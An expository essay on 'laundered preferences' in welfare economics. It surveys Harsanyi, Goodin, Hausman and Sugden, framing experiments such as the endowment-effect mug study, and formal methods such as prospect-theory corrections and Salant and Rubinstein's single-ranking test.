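# Laundered preferences: can a person's consistent underlying preferences be identified?

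## Why choices do not settle what a person prefers

A laundered preference is the preference a person would have without framing effects, false beliefs or reasoning errors. Other writers use the terms purified, latent or true preferences to mean much the same thing. The idea comes from welfare economics, which judges whether policies make people better off, and from related philosophy. It responds to the well-known problem that people's choices shift with how the options are presented. People agree to an operation far more readily when told that 90% of patients are alive five years later than when told that 10% are dead, although the odds are the same. A framing is a feature that changes how the options are presented but not the options themselves, such as the wording of a question, the order of a list or a pre-ticked box on a form. Some economists and philosophers hold that a consistent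 set of preferences lies beneath the shifting choices, and that an analyst can recover it by removing the distortions.

### What economists mean by a preference

In everyday speech a preference is one consideration among several. Jill would prefer wine with dinner, but she drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Economists usually need a wider sense, in which the promise counts too and Jill, all things considered, prefers water. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, uses this example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman to separate the two senses. Hausman defines a preference in the wider sense as a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, and total because it takes in everything that matters to the person. It need not be wise or well informed.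 Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, objects that economics needs no explicit definition of this sort. But laundering does need something like it, because only a judgement, not a bare record of what somebody picked, can be mistaken.

Economists cared about preferences partly because they offered a way to measure welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. On what Fanciullo calls the received view, people choose what they prefer, and getting what they prefer makes them better off, so observable choices measure welfare. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, quotes and rejects a blunt version of this rule, on which one policy is better for an individual than another exactly when the individual would choose it. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same idea with money. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*,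 explain that the analyst infers preferences from what people are willing to pay, and welfare from those preferences.

The steps from choice to preference and from preference to welfare can both fail. Someone who takes the bus because they wrongly believe the trains have stopped has not revealed a preference for buses. Someone who takes on a harm to spare a friend may get exactly what they prefer and be worse off. Hausman and McPherson therefore treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for people, and only when those people are looking after their own interests and judge them reasonably well. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) defends the stronger claim that satisfying preferences is what makes a person better off, provided the preferences rest on good information. Both views require the person's preferences to be stable enough for someone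 to consult them.

The standard theory of choice defines consistent preferences by four conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk. They are stable if they do not change during the period under study. They are context-independent if they stay the same when the framing, the setting or the other available options change but the options being compared do not. A shopper violates this last condition by preferring a small television to a medium one, then switching to the medium one when the shop adds a large one to the display.

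No one thinks real people meet these conditions exactly. The conditions also don't specify what a person should want, so someone who consistently sought out pain would meet them. Context-independence takes the most care to apply. Someone who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening is not inconsistent, because coffee at bedtime is a different option from coffee in the morning. A change in preference is inconsistent only if the things the person has reason to care about are all unchanged, so a good experiment on framing has to hold them fixed.

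### Mugs and snacks

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 students into three groups and gave every student a list of prices from $0 to $9.25. Sellers received a coffee mug to keep, then marked whether they would sell it at each price. Choosers received no mug and marked whether they would rather have a mug or that amount of cash. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87.

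The important comparison is between sellers and choosers, because at any given price members of both groups go home with either a mug or that amount of money. Wealth therefore cannot explain the gap between them. A second run with 117 students, with the price tags left on the mugs, gave medians of $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers.

Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation too. In a companion experiment, students first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, and the median buying and selling prices were the same. Under the same rules, the students then traded mugs, whose value they had to decide for themselves, and only about a fifth of the expected sales took place. Practice barely narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices in most of the repeated markets, though in one series of five rounds the sellers' median price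 fell from 3.8 times the buyers' to 1.8 times.

The typical seller valued the mug at $7.12, and the typical chooser at $3.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the experiment cannot show which figure is right. The gap looks irrational, because being told that you own a mug you could have had for the asking is a poor reason to double its value. But the sellers' figure may be too high or the choosers' figure too low.

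The buyers valued the mug at close to what the choosers did, but this does not establish that the choosers' valuations were undistorted. Both groups were thinking about gaining a mug, so they would share any distortion that comes with that viewpoint. Sellers were thinking about losing one, and Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to losses weighing more than equal gains. They concluded that the gap reflects a real difference in preferences, which depend on what a person starts with. If so, none of the groups made a mistake that laundering could correct.

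Read and van Leeuwen (1998) found a similar pattern with food in *Predicting Hunger*. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive a week later. Among those due to receive it in the late afternoon, 44% chose fruit over crisps, nuts or chocolate when asked just after lunch, but only 22% did when asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungry. For snacks due after lunch, the figures were 74% and 56%. Being hungry now is no reason to want a different snack in a week's time. When the day came, the researchers let everyone choose again, and in each group between 62% and 82% of those who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy. Hardly anyone switched the other way. These choices leave open which snack the employees preferred, even if a dietician might favour the ones made after lunch on health grounds.

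Some choices are easier to judge. Infante and colleagues grant that a customer who buys the same electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price regardless of what the customer thinks. There is no such independent ranking for mugs and apples.

### Preferences made while choosing

Asking which valuation is correct presumes that one of them could be. A line of research in psychology casts doubt on this. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a review from 1995, traces it back to experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran with simple bets, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair looked like this:

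| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Likely win | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips |

Gamblers chose between two bets, a likely win and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average. They later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the likely win put a higher price on the long shot.

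Choosing between two bets and pricing them are two ways of finding out which one a person values more. Standard theory requires both to give the same answer, which is known as procedure invariance. Psychologists found reversals, in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them, but the reversals still occurred.

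Later work traced much of the cause to the pricing. People tended to price the long shot so high that, when offered a choice between that amount in cash and the bet, they preferred the cash. The suggested explanation is that naming a price, which is an amount of money, draws attention to the size of the prize. Slovic and two colleagues tested this by replacing cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic adds that calling the price too high means only that it disagrees with the choice, not that the choice is the true preference.

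Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar decisions often have no existing preference to consult, so they build one on the spot from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 2006 collection that shares its title with Slovic's article, Lichtenstein and Slovic present this as one of the main themes of three decades of research. The article illustrates the difference between reporting a preference and building one with an old joke about baseball umpires. One umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, while another insists that they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Laundering requires people to be like the first umpire, reporting with some bias on a value that already exists.

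It is unclear how often people construct preferences when asked for them, rather than reporting ones they already have. Slovic's examples are gambles, careers, homes and surgery, not everyday goods such as mugs, although few people have had to name a price for a mug they were given five minutes ago. Market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency eventually eliminated preference reversals. The participants may have discovered what they had preferred all along, or they may have learned a rule for avoiding penalties and would have learned a different one under different penalties.

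Experiments in Simon (2008) raise the same difficulty. People's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to baseline within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. Simon takes this to show that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions. A defender of laundering could reply that an underlying preference would produce just this return to baseline. But the baseline is a set of answers to questions put in one particular way, and its durability does not show that people would have given the same answers if asked differently.

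### The problem in symbols

Write U(x, f) for the value that a person's choices reveal for option x under framing f, where f can also cover settings such as the time of day. Laundering assumes that this value has two parts:

U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f)

Suppose a person values option x under framing f at U(x, f) = V(x) + b(x, f), where V is the laundered preference, which depends only on the option, and b is the bias from the framing, which can be positive or negative. The person picks x over y if U(x, f) is greater than U(y, f). Someone whose laundered preference is for x will therefore pick y whenever the framing favours y by more than V(x) exceeds V(y), so framing most easily changes the choice when V(x) and V(y) are close.

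For the mug, treat the two medians as if they came from one person, although they came from different students. Then U(mug, selling) is $7.12 and U(mug, choosing) is $3.12. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference in bias of $4.00, and V cancels out. Each of these divisions fits the data perfectly:

| V(mug) | b when selling | b when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| $3.12 | +$4.00 | $0 |
| $5.12 | +$2.00 | −$2.00 |
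| $7.12 | $0 | −$4.00 |

Testing more framings does not help by itself, since each one adds a new number and a new unknown bias. If an analyst adds any amount to V for a given option and subtracts the same amount from b under every framing, the predicted choices stay the same. Even the choices of someone who picked at random could be written in this form. The analyst can learn something about a person from the equation only by restricting b, for instance by assuming that the bias is zero under a specified framing. The electricity tariffs require no such restriction, because the analyst knows how V must rank them before looking at any choices.

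One natural restriction is that a framing biases everybody by roughly the same amount. If so, people who place a higher V on an item should both demand more to sell it and offer more to buy it, and the two prices should be correlated across people. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, surveyed 4,000 American adults, using lotteries instead of the mugs used in earlier work. They found the usual gap between selling and buying prices, but the two prices were at best weakly correlated. Perhaps biases vary so much between people that they hide the differences in V, or the answers were noisy, or there was little V to detect. They also found little connection between the gap and people's aversion to losses in risky bets. This casts doubt on the usual explanation of the gap. It is also a problem for laundering, because an analyst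 who does not know what causes a bias will struggle to say where it is absent.

Two questions follow. The first is whether V exists, meaning that a person has a stable ranking which framings distort, as if it were held by what critics call an "inner rational agent". The second is whether anyone can find V by observing only U, which is usually all that is available to recommender systems, the software that ranks items for users based on their past behavior. V could exist and still be impossible to find from U. A method that returns a value for V also wouldn't prove that the person had one, because the equation can be made to fit anybody.

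## From true preferences to laundered preferences, 1977 to 2012

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that people have deeper preferences than the ones their behaviour shows, and that moral decisions should rest on the deeper ones. The experiments with mugs and snacks later put this idea in doubt. Harsanyi's essay, reprinted in a 1982 collection, defends a version of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right rules and policies are those that produce the most total utility.

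### Harsanyi's true preferences

Nineteenth-century utilitarians defined utility as pleasure and the absence of pain, while G. E. Moore defined it as mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi rejected both views in favour of what he called preference autonomy, the principle that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

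This leaves a difficulty, because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. A utilitarian who counts pleasure can easily explain such cases by saying that the thing the person wants won't bring any. Harsanyi had given up outside standards of this kind, so he argued that to call something bad for a person who wants it is to claim that it conflicts with what that person prefers at some deeper level.

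He therefore distinguished two kinds of preference. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour reveals, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. He thought social utility should be built only from true preferences.

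In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi renamed the two kinds "actual" and "informed" preferences and gave an example. Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him and medicine B would do nothing, but he believes B is the better drug and asks for it. His actual preference is for B, while his informed preference is for A.

The example works because Ron lacks one fact and clearly wants to get well, so anyone who knows the fact can work out what he would prefer if he knew it too. In the harder case of the mug experiment, sellers and choosers had the same information, so more facts would probably not have brought their valuations together. More careful reasoning might have, but Harsanyi does not explain how a careful reasoner puts a price on a mug. His third condition has a similar gap, because an office worker choosing next week's snack may be hungry or full, and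 neither state is obviously more conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi also writes of *the* preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, as if there could be only one set. If a seller and a chooser each reflected with perfect care and still disagreed by a dollar, his definition would give no way to decide between them.

Harsanyi used addiction as his own test case. A drug user has strong reasons both to stop and to carry on, and Harsanyi held that only the user's considered judgement can settle which is in the user's interest. Someone who decides after reflection to quit, and then gives in to the next urge, still has an informed preference for quitting. Willingness to seek medical help is a sign that the preference is serious. The same rule can favour continued use, since a dying patient in great pain may reasonably want to stay on an addictive painkiller. Freud, by contrast,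 refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment.

Harsanyi added that some apparent preferences are spurious and should not count. His examples are a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day and the tastes of a person who has pretended to like fashionable things for so long that they no longer know what they like. The second example raises a difficulty for his view, since a person who cannot tell what they really prefer may have no settled underlying preference.

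How much depends on deciding what counts as an error can be seen from a lottery example in the 1977 essay. Mr X pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Write p for his chance of winning. Buying the ticket makes sense for him only if

p × (utility of winning $1,000) ≥ (disutility of losing $5)

With p = 1/1,000, the prize must matter to Mr X at least 1,000 times as much as the stake, although it is only 200 times as much money. Harsanyi concludes that Mr X must want the $1,000 unusually badly, perhaps for the deposit on a car he needs. But if Mr X wrongly believes his chance is 1/200, a ratio of 200 to 1 is enough, and he need not want the prize unusually badly. The purchase would then be a mistake rather than the expression of a true preference, as Harsanyi reads it, and Mr X would keep his $5 if he knew the real odds. The purchase alone fits both explanations, so an analyst would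 have to ask Mr X what he thinks the odds are, or find out whether he needs the money for a car.

### Correcting errors and excluding content

Harsanyi excluded sadistic, envious, resentful and malicious preferences from social utility, even when they were true preferences by his definition. A sadist could have all the facts, reason perfectly, be calm and still want to hurt people. Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else.

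The political theorist Robert Goodin started from such cases in *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 1995), a chapter first published as an essay in 1986. He observed that a simple count of utility treats a sadist's enjoyment like a starving person's relief at getting a meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights that block cruel policies. Goodin called this an output filter because it removes certain options whatever their utility. He preferred an input filter, which excludes certain preferences from the count.

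The two filters can lead to different decisions. Suppose a majority would enjoy seeing a minority humiliated. A constitution can rule out the most humiliating policy, but if officials still count the majority's enjoyment, it will affect how they rank the remaining policies. Goodin's main objection is that officials disrespect the minority by counting that enjoyment at all.

Goodin offered five grounds for setting preferences aside, and tried to derive each of them from people's own preferences or from the reasons for counting preferences at all. They do different work:

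| Ground | What it sets aside | Its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting preferences from choices | Choices made in ignorance, or swayed by how the options were set out | Corrects an error |
| Preferences about preferences | Urges that people wish they did not have | Corrects a failure of will |
| Implied preferences | A wish that conflicts with the person's wider aims | Corrects reasoning, or so Goodin argues |
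| Reciprocal forbearance | Meddlesome wishes that people agree to give up if others do too | Excludes content |
| The logic of adding up preferences | Wishes at odds with the sympathy that makes preferences count | Excludes content |

Correcting an error changes the analyst's estimate of what a person prefers, which the last section called V, whereas excluding a preference because of its content leaves V unchanged but gives that preference no weight in the decision. Suppose a man wants his neighbour's shop to fail because he believes the neighbour cheated him. If the belief is false, telling him so may remove the wish. If he knows the truth and still wants the shop to fail, the wish is one of his laundered preferences, and anyone who ignores it is making a moral judgement about which preferences should count.

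Goodin's treatment of implied preferences blurs this line. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who understands the risks of the road but refuses to wear a seat belt. Given the driver's plans and commitments, Dworkin expects to find an inconsistency in the driver's calculations. This is a claim about bad reasoning, and it could be right or wrong. Goodin then applies the same approach to the sadist. He argues that a sadist gets more satisfaction from degrading a person than from kicking a dog only because society recognises that people have greater dignity, so the sadist's own wishes imply a preference that public policy should protect human dignity. This may hold for a sadist who relishes having power over an equal, but it fails for one who simply enjoys causing pain. That sadist's wishes are just as objectionable, and the only way to set them aside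 is to exclude them openly.

Later writers kept using "laundering" to mean exclusion. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, used the heading "Laundering Preferences" for a discussion of political, moral, altruistic and antisocial preferences, along with external preferences, which concern what happens to other people. Laundering in the sense of correction is narrower, and evidence can bear on it directly. An experiment might reveal what people would choose if they knew more, but it could not establish that malice should count for nothing. Distinguishing the two senses also guards against a familiar abuse, in which officials describe preferences they disapprove of as mistakes.

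Goodin thought that people do much of the exclusion for themselves. Anthropologists observing Thai village meetings reported that villagers voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that community values gained influence as the discussion went on. Goodin's other example is how people value the future. The risk of dying before a benefit arrives gives a person a reason to discount it. On mid-century mortality figures, that risk alone justified a discount rate of about 0.4% a year for a 40-year-old American and 2.15% for an Indian of the same age. Yet voters support projects whose benefits will arrive only after they are dead.

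In his account, people have several rankings and use different ones in different settings. He did not describe the public vote as revealing a truer preference than the private choice. Having several rankings is a problem for anyone who wants to find a single V for each person. A defender of laundering can reply that voting on a dam for everybody and spending one's own savings are different options, just as coffee in the morning and coffee at bedtime are. This reply is reasonable here because the consequences differ, but it would not help with the mugs, where the consequences were the same.

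### Why satisfying laundered preferences is not welfare

Harsanyi asked what a moral decision-maker should count. Economists who use preferences to measure welfare face a narrower problem. In 2009, Hausman and McPherson refused to equate welfare with the satisfaction of actual preferences, because people's preferences can rest on false beliefs or involve sacrifices for others.

Laundering looks like a natural repair because economists could keep their methods and treat mistakes as noise. Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) discusses it as the approximation rationale, the view that welfare is at least approximately the satisfaction of laundered preferences. An economist who measures how far people get what they actually want is then measuring welfare with some error, and can reduce the error by correcting the preferences.

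Hausman argues that the approximation view fails, partly because preferences, in his sense, include concern for others, and better information and reasoning do not make them selfish. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch describes someone who knowingly drinks water laced with arsenic because nothing else will convince the authorities that the supply for millions of people is poisoned. Drinking it satisfies her preference but kills her, and she has made no mistake that laundering could correct.

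The view is flawed even as an approximation. Errors in both directions may cancel out across a population, but this measure increasingly overstates how well a person's life is going as that person sacrifices more for others. Most shopping involves little sacrifice, so the problem might be small for the price of cereal. It is likely to be larger for decisions about children, charity or the environment, where people often have somebody else's good in mind.

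A supporter of the view could launder preferences more thoroughly and keep only the self-interested part of each. But to decide which part is self-interested, the analyst must already have an idea of what is good for the person, which the theory was supposed to provide. The analyst would also be excluding preferences for their content again, as Harsanyi did when he excluded malice because he thought it had no moral claim. Generosity would now have to be excluded too, only because it is a poor guide to how well the generous person is doing.

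Harsanyi might have answered that a person's good cannot consist in anything else. If a fully informed person still prefers one life to another, Harsanyi could ask by what standard anyone else might call the preferred life worse. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* shows that philosophers still hold views of this kind. Hausman thinks economists can avoid the dispute.

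### Preferences as evidence

Hausman instead treats preferences as evidence of welfare, an account he had developed with McPherson. An economist can learn about people's welfare from what they prefer without believing that welfare consists in getting it, just as a doctor can learn about a patient's health from their temperature without believing that health consists in having a certain temperature. He holds that preferences can be evidence of welfare whichever theory of welfare is correct.

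They can do so only when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hersch spells this out as three assumptions about a person whose choices are to count as evidence:

- The person has true beliefs about the available options.
- The person is competent to judge which of them is better for them.
- The person is choosing with their own well-being in view.

Ron's request for the wrong medicine breaks the first assumption. Hersch's examples of breaking the others include someone whose judgement is clouded by emotional distress, and a slightly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger. A smoker who knows that quitting would be better but lights up anyway is a different case, because the smoker's beliefs and judgement are sound but the choice does not follow them.

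The smoker also shows why an economist might look beyond a single choice. Goodin treats smokers' failed attempts to quit as better evidence of their deeper preferences than the cigarettes they keep buying, in *Liberalism and the best-judge principle*, the chapter before his essay on laundering in the 1995 book. On the evidential account, the attempts are then also better evidence of what is good for the smokers, provided they want to quit for their own benefit. A parent who tries to quit only to set an example to a child is again a harder case.

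So Hausman can reject the claim that welfare consists in satisfying laundered preferences and still find laundering useful. Infante and colleagues list him among those who endorse laundering. Correcting false beliefs and poor reasoning helps to meet the conditions under which preferences are good evidence of welfare. It does not make people self-interested, so an economist has to check for that separately.

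Checking the conditions takes some knowledge of what is good for people. Hausman accepts this but thinks that platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, which people can believe without a philosophical theory. This raises the worry that an economist who already knows what is good for people has little reason to study their preferences. Hersch suggests a charitable answer. The economist can use the easy cases that platitudes cover to learn when people judge well. Preferences then provide evidence in similar cases that no platitude covers, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

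In 2015 the philosopher Alex Sarch objected that this defence of welfare economics was incomplete, because preferences may be only weak evidence of welfare. He argued that Hausman and McPherson still had to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are in some other sense the best evidence available. A preference that picked out the better option 55% of the time would be evidence, but a government using it to decide whether to build a hospital would want to know whether the figure was 55% or 90%.

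One reply is that the conditions themselves make preferences reliable, since people who care about their own interests and judge them well will mostly prefer what is good for them. This is close to true by definition, so someone still has to show that particular people, making particular choices, are good judges.

Checking preferences against easy cases is more promising. If nearly everyone picks the cheaper of two identical electricity tariffs, that is some reason to trust their judgement about tariffs. If many do not, an economist has learned something about when to be careful. But good judgement about tariffs may be a poor guide to how well the same people make harder choices, such as between careers or treatments. According to Slovic, people often construct their preferences when decisions are complex and unfamiliar, and these are also the decisions that platitudes are least likely to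 settle.

One could also meet Sarch's demand by showing that preferences, even if not very reliable, are better evidence of welfare than the alternatives. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, had already argued that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction than by happiness, because the notion of happiness is ambiguous and there are serious objections to identifying it with welfare. But these arguments do not rule out happiness as *evidence* of welfare, which is the role he gives to preferences. Hersch similarly argues that the platitudes supporting the use of preferences also support the use of life satisfaction surveys, records of how people felt during the previous day, and figures on life expectancy. When these measures disagree with preferences about a policy, the evidential account gives no reason to favor preferences.

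People can express a preference about a policy or product that does not exist yet, but they can report satisfaction only with what they have lived through. This makes preferences useful but not necessarily accurate, so Sarch's objection stands until someone checks preferences of a given kind against other signs of how people's lives are going.

The evidential account also makes it more urgent to identify laundered preferences. Harsanyi called informed preferences "theoretical constructs", which nobody can observe directly, and in 1977 he had admitted that reliable information about true preferences is often lacking. He could accept this because he was defining utility, and a definition can be correct even if nobody can apply it. But economists can use laundered preferences as evidence only if someone can work out what they are. An economist who wants to know how much good a mug would do a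 typical student cannot rely on both the sellers' valuation and the choosers'. In 2016, Hausman proposed ways to work out laundered preferences from answers like these.

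## Formal methods for choices that depend on framing, 2001 to 2009

By then, economists had published three formal procedures for such cases. All three start from records of what people chose under different framings, but they differ in how much they assume about V, the stable underlying ranking an analyst hopes to find. One calculates V, another tests whether the choices could come from a single ranking, and the third does not use V and leaves some options unranked.

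### Subtracting loss aversion

Public health systems need to know how bad people think it is to live with various illnesses so they can decide which treatments to fund. Surveys put each state of health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Two standard survey questions should produce the same number for the same state of health, but they don't. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) addressed this problem in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*.

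An interviewer can ask what chance of full health would make a gamble between full health and death exactly as good as living with chronic back pain for certain. The interviewer can also fix the chance and ask which state of health, for certain, would be exactly as good as the gamble. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, someone who answers 80% to the first question gives back pain a utility of 0.8. Asked the second question about an 80% gamble, the same person should name back pain or something equally bad. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation*, says that people usually name a better state of health.

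Bleichrodt and colleagues attributed the difference to the reference point, the outcome from which people measure gains and losses. When the interviewer offers back pain for certain, people take it as their reference point and see death as a loss, but when the interviewer starts with the gamble, they see anything better than death as a gain. If losses weigh more than gains, people will demand better odds in the first case.

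To describe such choices they adapted cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman had developed to predict how people actually choose under risk. In the adapted version, as Sugden sets it out, the value of outcome x seen from reference point r is:

u*(x | r) = u(x), if x is at least as good as r

u*(x | r) = u(r) − λ[u(r) − u(x)], if x is worse than r

Here u is the person's basic utility and λ measures loss aversion, so when λ is 2 a loss counts double. The model also replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people react more to a change in probability near 0 or 1 than to the same change in the middle. The analyst then takes three steps:

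1. Fit the model to the person's choices, to estimate u, λ and the decision weights.
2. Keep u, but set λ to 1 and put the actual probabilities back in place of the weights.
3. Rank the options by expected utility, V = Σ p × u(x), where p is the probability of each outcome.

For the person who wanted an 80% chance of full health, suppose that λ is 2 and ignore the decision weights. Death then has the value u(pain) − 2u(pain), or −u(pain), and the person's answer implies:

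u(pain) = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × u(pain)

This gives back pain a utility of about 0.67 instead of 0.8. It also explains the conflicting answers. When the person is asked to match an 80% gamble in the second format, where nothing looks like a loss, they name a state worth 0.8, which is better than back pain.

The same correction can reverse a decision. Suppose a homeowner could buy an efficient boiler that has an even chance of saving €1,500 or losing €1,000 overall, and that u is simply the amount of money. With losses counted double, the boiler is worth:

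0.5 × €1,500 − 2 × 0.5 × €1,000 = −€250

With losses counted once, it is worth:

0.5 × €1,500 − 0.5 × €1,000 = +€250

The homeowner declines to buy the boiler, but the analyst concludes that the homeowner's laundered preference is to buy it. Anyone whose λ is above 1.5 would refuse this gamble, and an analyst using this procedure would overrule every such refusal.

But an analyst cannot infer λ from a single refusal. The homeowner might refuse because losing €1,000 would mean missing a mortgage payment. In that case u falls steeply, and there is no bias to remove. To separate the effect of λ from that of u, the analyst needs choices between the same final outcomes seen from different reference points, and has to assume that the reference point affects choices only through λ and the weights. This assumption restricts b, the bias from the framing, and any estimate of V requires some restriction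 on b.

Bleichrodt and colleagues called their corrections speculative, because they took the sizes of the two biases from figures suggested by prospect theory. Typical figures may work for a population average but poorly for individuals, whose biases may differ widely. Still, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question in an experiment on health states. Sugden accepts this as evidence that loss aversion causes the discrepancy. He denies that it shows the corrected figures are the true ones, because that conclusion depends on how Bleichrodt and colleagues define true utility.

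### Why expected utility?

The critics mainly object to setting λ to 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues justified this by assuming that expected utility is "the right normative model for decision under uncertainty". Without that assumption, a λ of 2 just describes how a person feels about losses.

Sugden asks why anyone should treat the expected utility part of the model as the person's real preferences. That part predicts choices fairly well because it captures three tendencies: people are drawn to better outcomes, better odds and, usually, safer options. Prospect theory predicts somewhat better because it adds loss aversion and uneven sensitivity to probability. The better fit is evidence that people have all five tendencies, but it doesn't show that the first three are preferences and the other two are mistakes.

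Expected utility theory also requires only that choices be consistent with one another, so it doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices to revise. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. The theory rules out this combination, because the first pair of options is the second pair with the same 89% chance of $500,000 added to each. But Infante and colleagues point out that the theory allows a person to choose the safer option in both pairs or the riskier option in both, and doesn't favour either pattern. Bleichrodt and colleagues' procedure would use the fitted u to pick one, so the result depends on how the analyst modelled u.

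Different models can lead to opposite conclusions about a person's laundered preferences. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version, people also become less sensitive to each extra euro as a gain or loss grows. Bleichrodt and colleagues left this out of their model, so their utility function u includes its effect. Suppose the winner of a competition takes €100 rather than an even chance of €250 or nothing, and sees both prizes as gains. This choice fits both models. Leaving decision weights aside, Bleichrodt and colleagues' model attributes the winner's caution to u, so the preference for the €100 survives laundering. Sugden infers that Tversky and Kahneman would have counted the declining sensitivity as another bias. Removing it makes the gamble worth about €125, so the laundered preference is for the gamble.

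If u were V, a context-independent ranking, it should also apply to kinds of decision other than the one used to measure it. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory*, compared utilities calculated with prospect theory and with expected utility. The prospect theory utilities better predicted people's choices and rankings when the decisions involved risk, but not when they involved outcomes at different times. The researchers warned against assuming that health utilities carry over from one kind of decision to another.

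The 2001 proposal was modest. Bleichrodt and colleagues conceded that the existence of true preferences was controversial, and they blamed the inconsistencies on the surveys rather than the respondents. They recommended the formula only where nobody could ask respondents to reconsider their answers. For example, a physician treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's conflicting survey answers to go on, but must still choose a treatment. In *If nudge cannot be applied*, Li, Li and Wakker (2014) argued similarly that nobody can always avoid paternalism or always respect consumers' own choices.

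Sugden interprets the procedure without assuming that people have true preferences. Private citizens may treat each decision separately, but officials owe the public consistent reasons. Officials could therefore adjust citizens' answers to fit a rule they think right for public decisions. Sugden calls this adjustment regularisation. On this reading, setting λ to 1 is the officials' own judgement, and they have to defend it as such. This seems the better defence of the formula, but officials who rely on it can no longer claim to have found what each citizen prefers.

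### Testing for a single ranking

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, worked at a more general level, without committing themselves to one psychological model. They write c(A, f) for the option that a person chooses from the set A under frame f. Their frames include not only list orders and defaults but also limits on how many options the person has time to consider. Now collect everything that the person would choose from A under at least one frame:

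C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f}

A single ranking fits these data if, for every set A, the options in C(A) are exactly the ones at the top of the ranking. Salant and Rubinstein prove that a complete and transitive ranking of this kind exists if two conditions hold:

- Under any one frame, the person chooses as if from a fixed ranking, although different frames may bring different rankings into play.
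- If the person chooses x from A under some frame and y from B under some frame, and y is also in A, then under some frame the person chooses x from A and B combined.

The reasoning behind the second condition is that x can match y, and y can match everything in B, so x should be able to match everything in B too.

The mug experiment shows how choices can fail this test. If the median seller, at $7.12, and the median chooser, at $3.12, are treated as one person under two frames, that person takes $4 over the mug as a chooser but keeps the mug over $6 as a seller. The second condition then requires a frame under which the person takes $4 when the mug and $6 are also on offer, which no sensible person would do. The choices fit only an incomplete ranking, in which any sum above $7.12 ranks above the mug, any sum below $3.12 ranks below it, and the sums in between are not ranked against it.

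Passing the test would not show that the ranking is a preference. A shopper might, for example, take the first good-enough phone on a list. The ranking that fits these choices ties all the good-enough phones at the top, but the shopper may well like some of them more than others, and would be better served by a list that put those first.

Another shopper considers only the first few phones they notice and picks the best of those. Across all the frames, the fitted ranking puts phone a above phone b only if the shopper both prefers a and notices it earlier. Preference and attention affect the ranking in the same way, so an analyst could swap them and predict the same C(A) for every set. If enough advertising could persuade a shopper to buy any of the products on sale, every product is in C(A), and the analyst can learn nothing from the fitted ranking.

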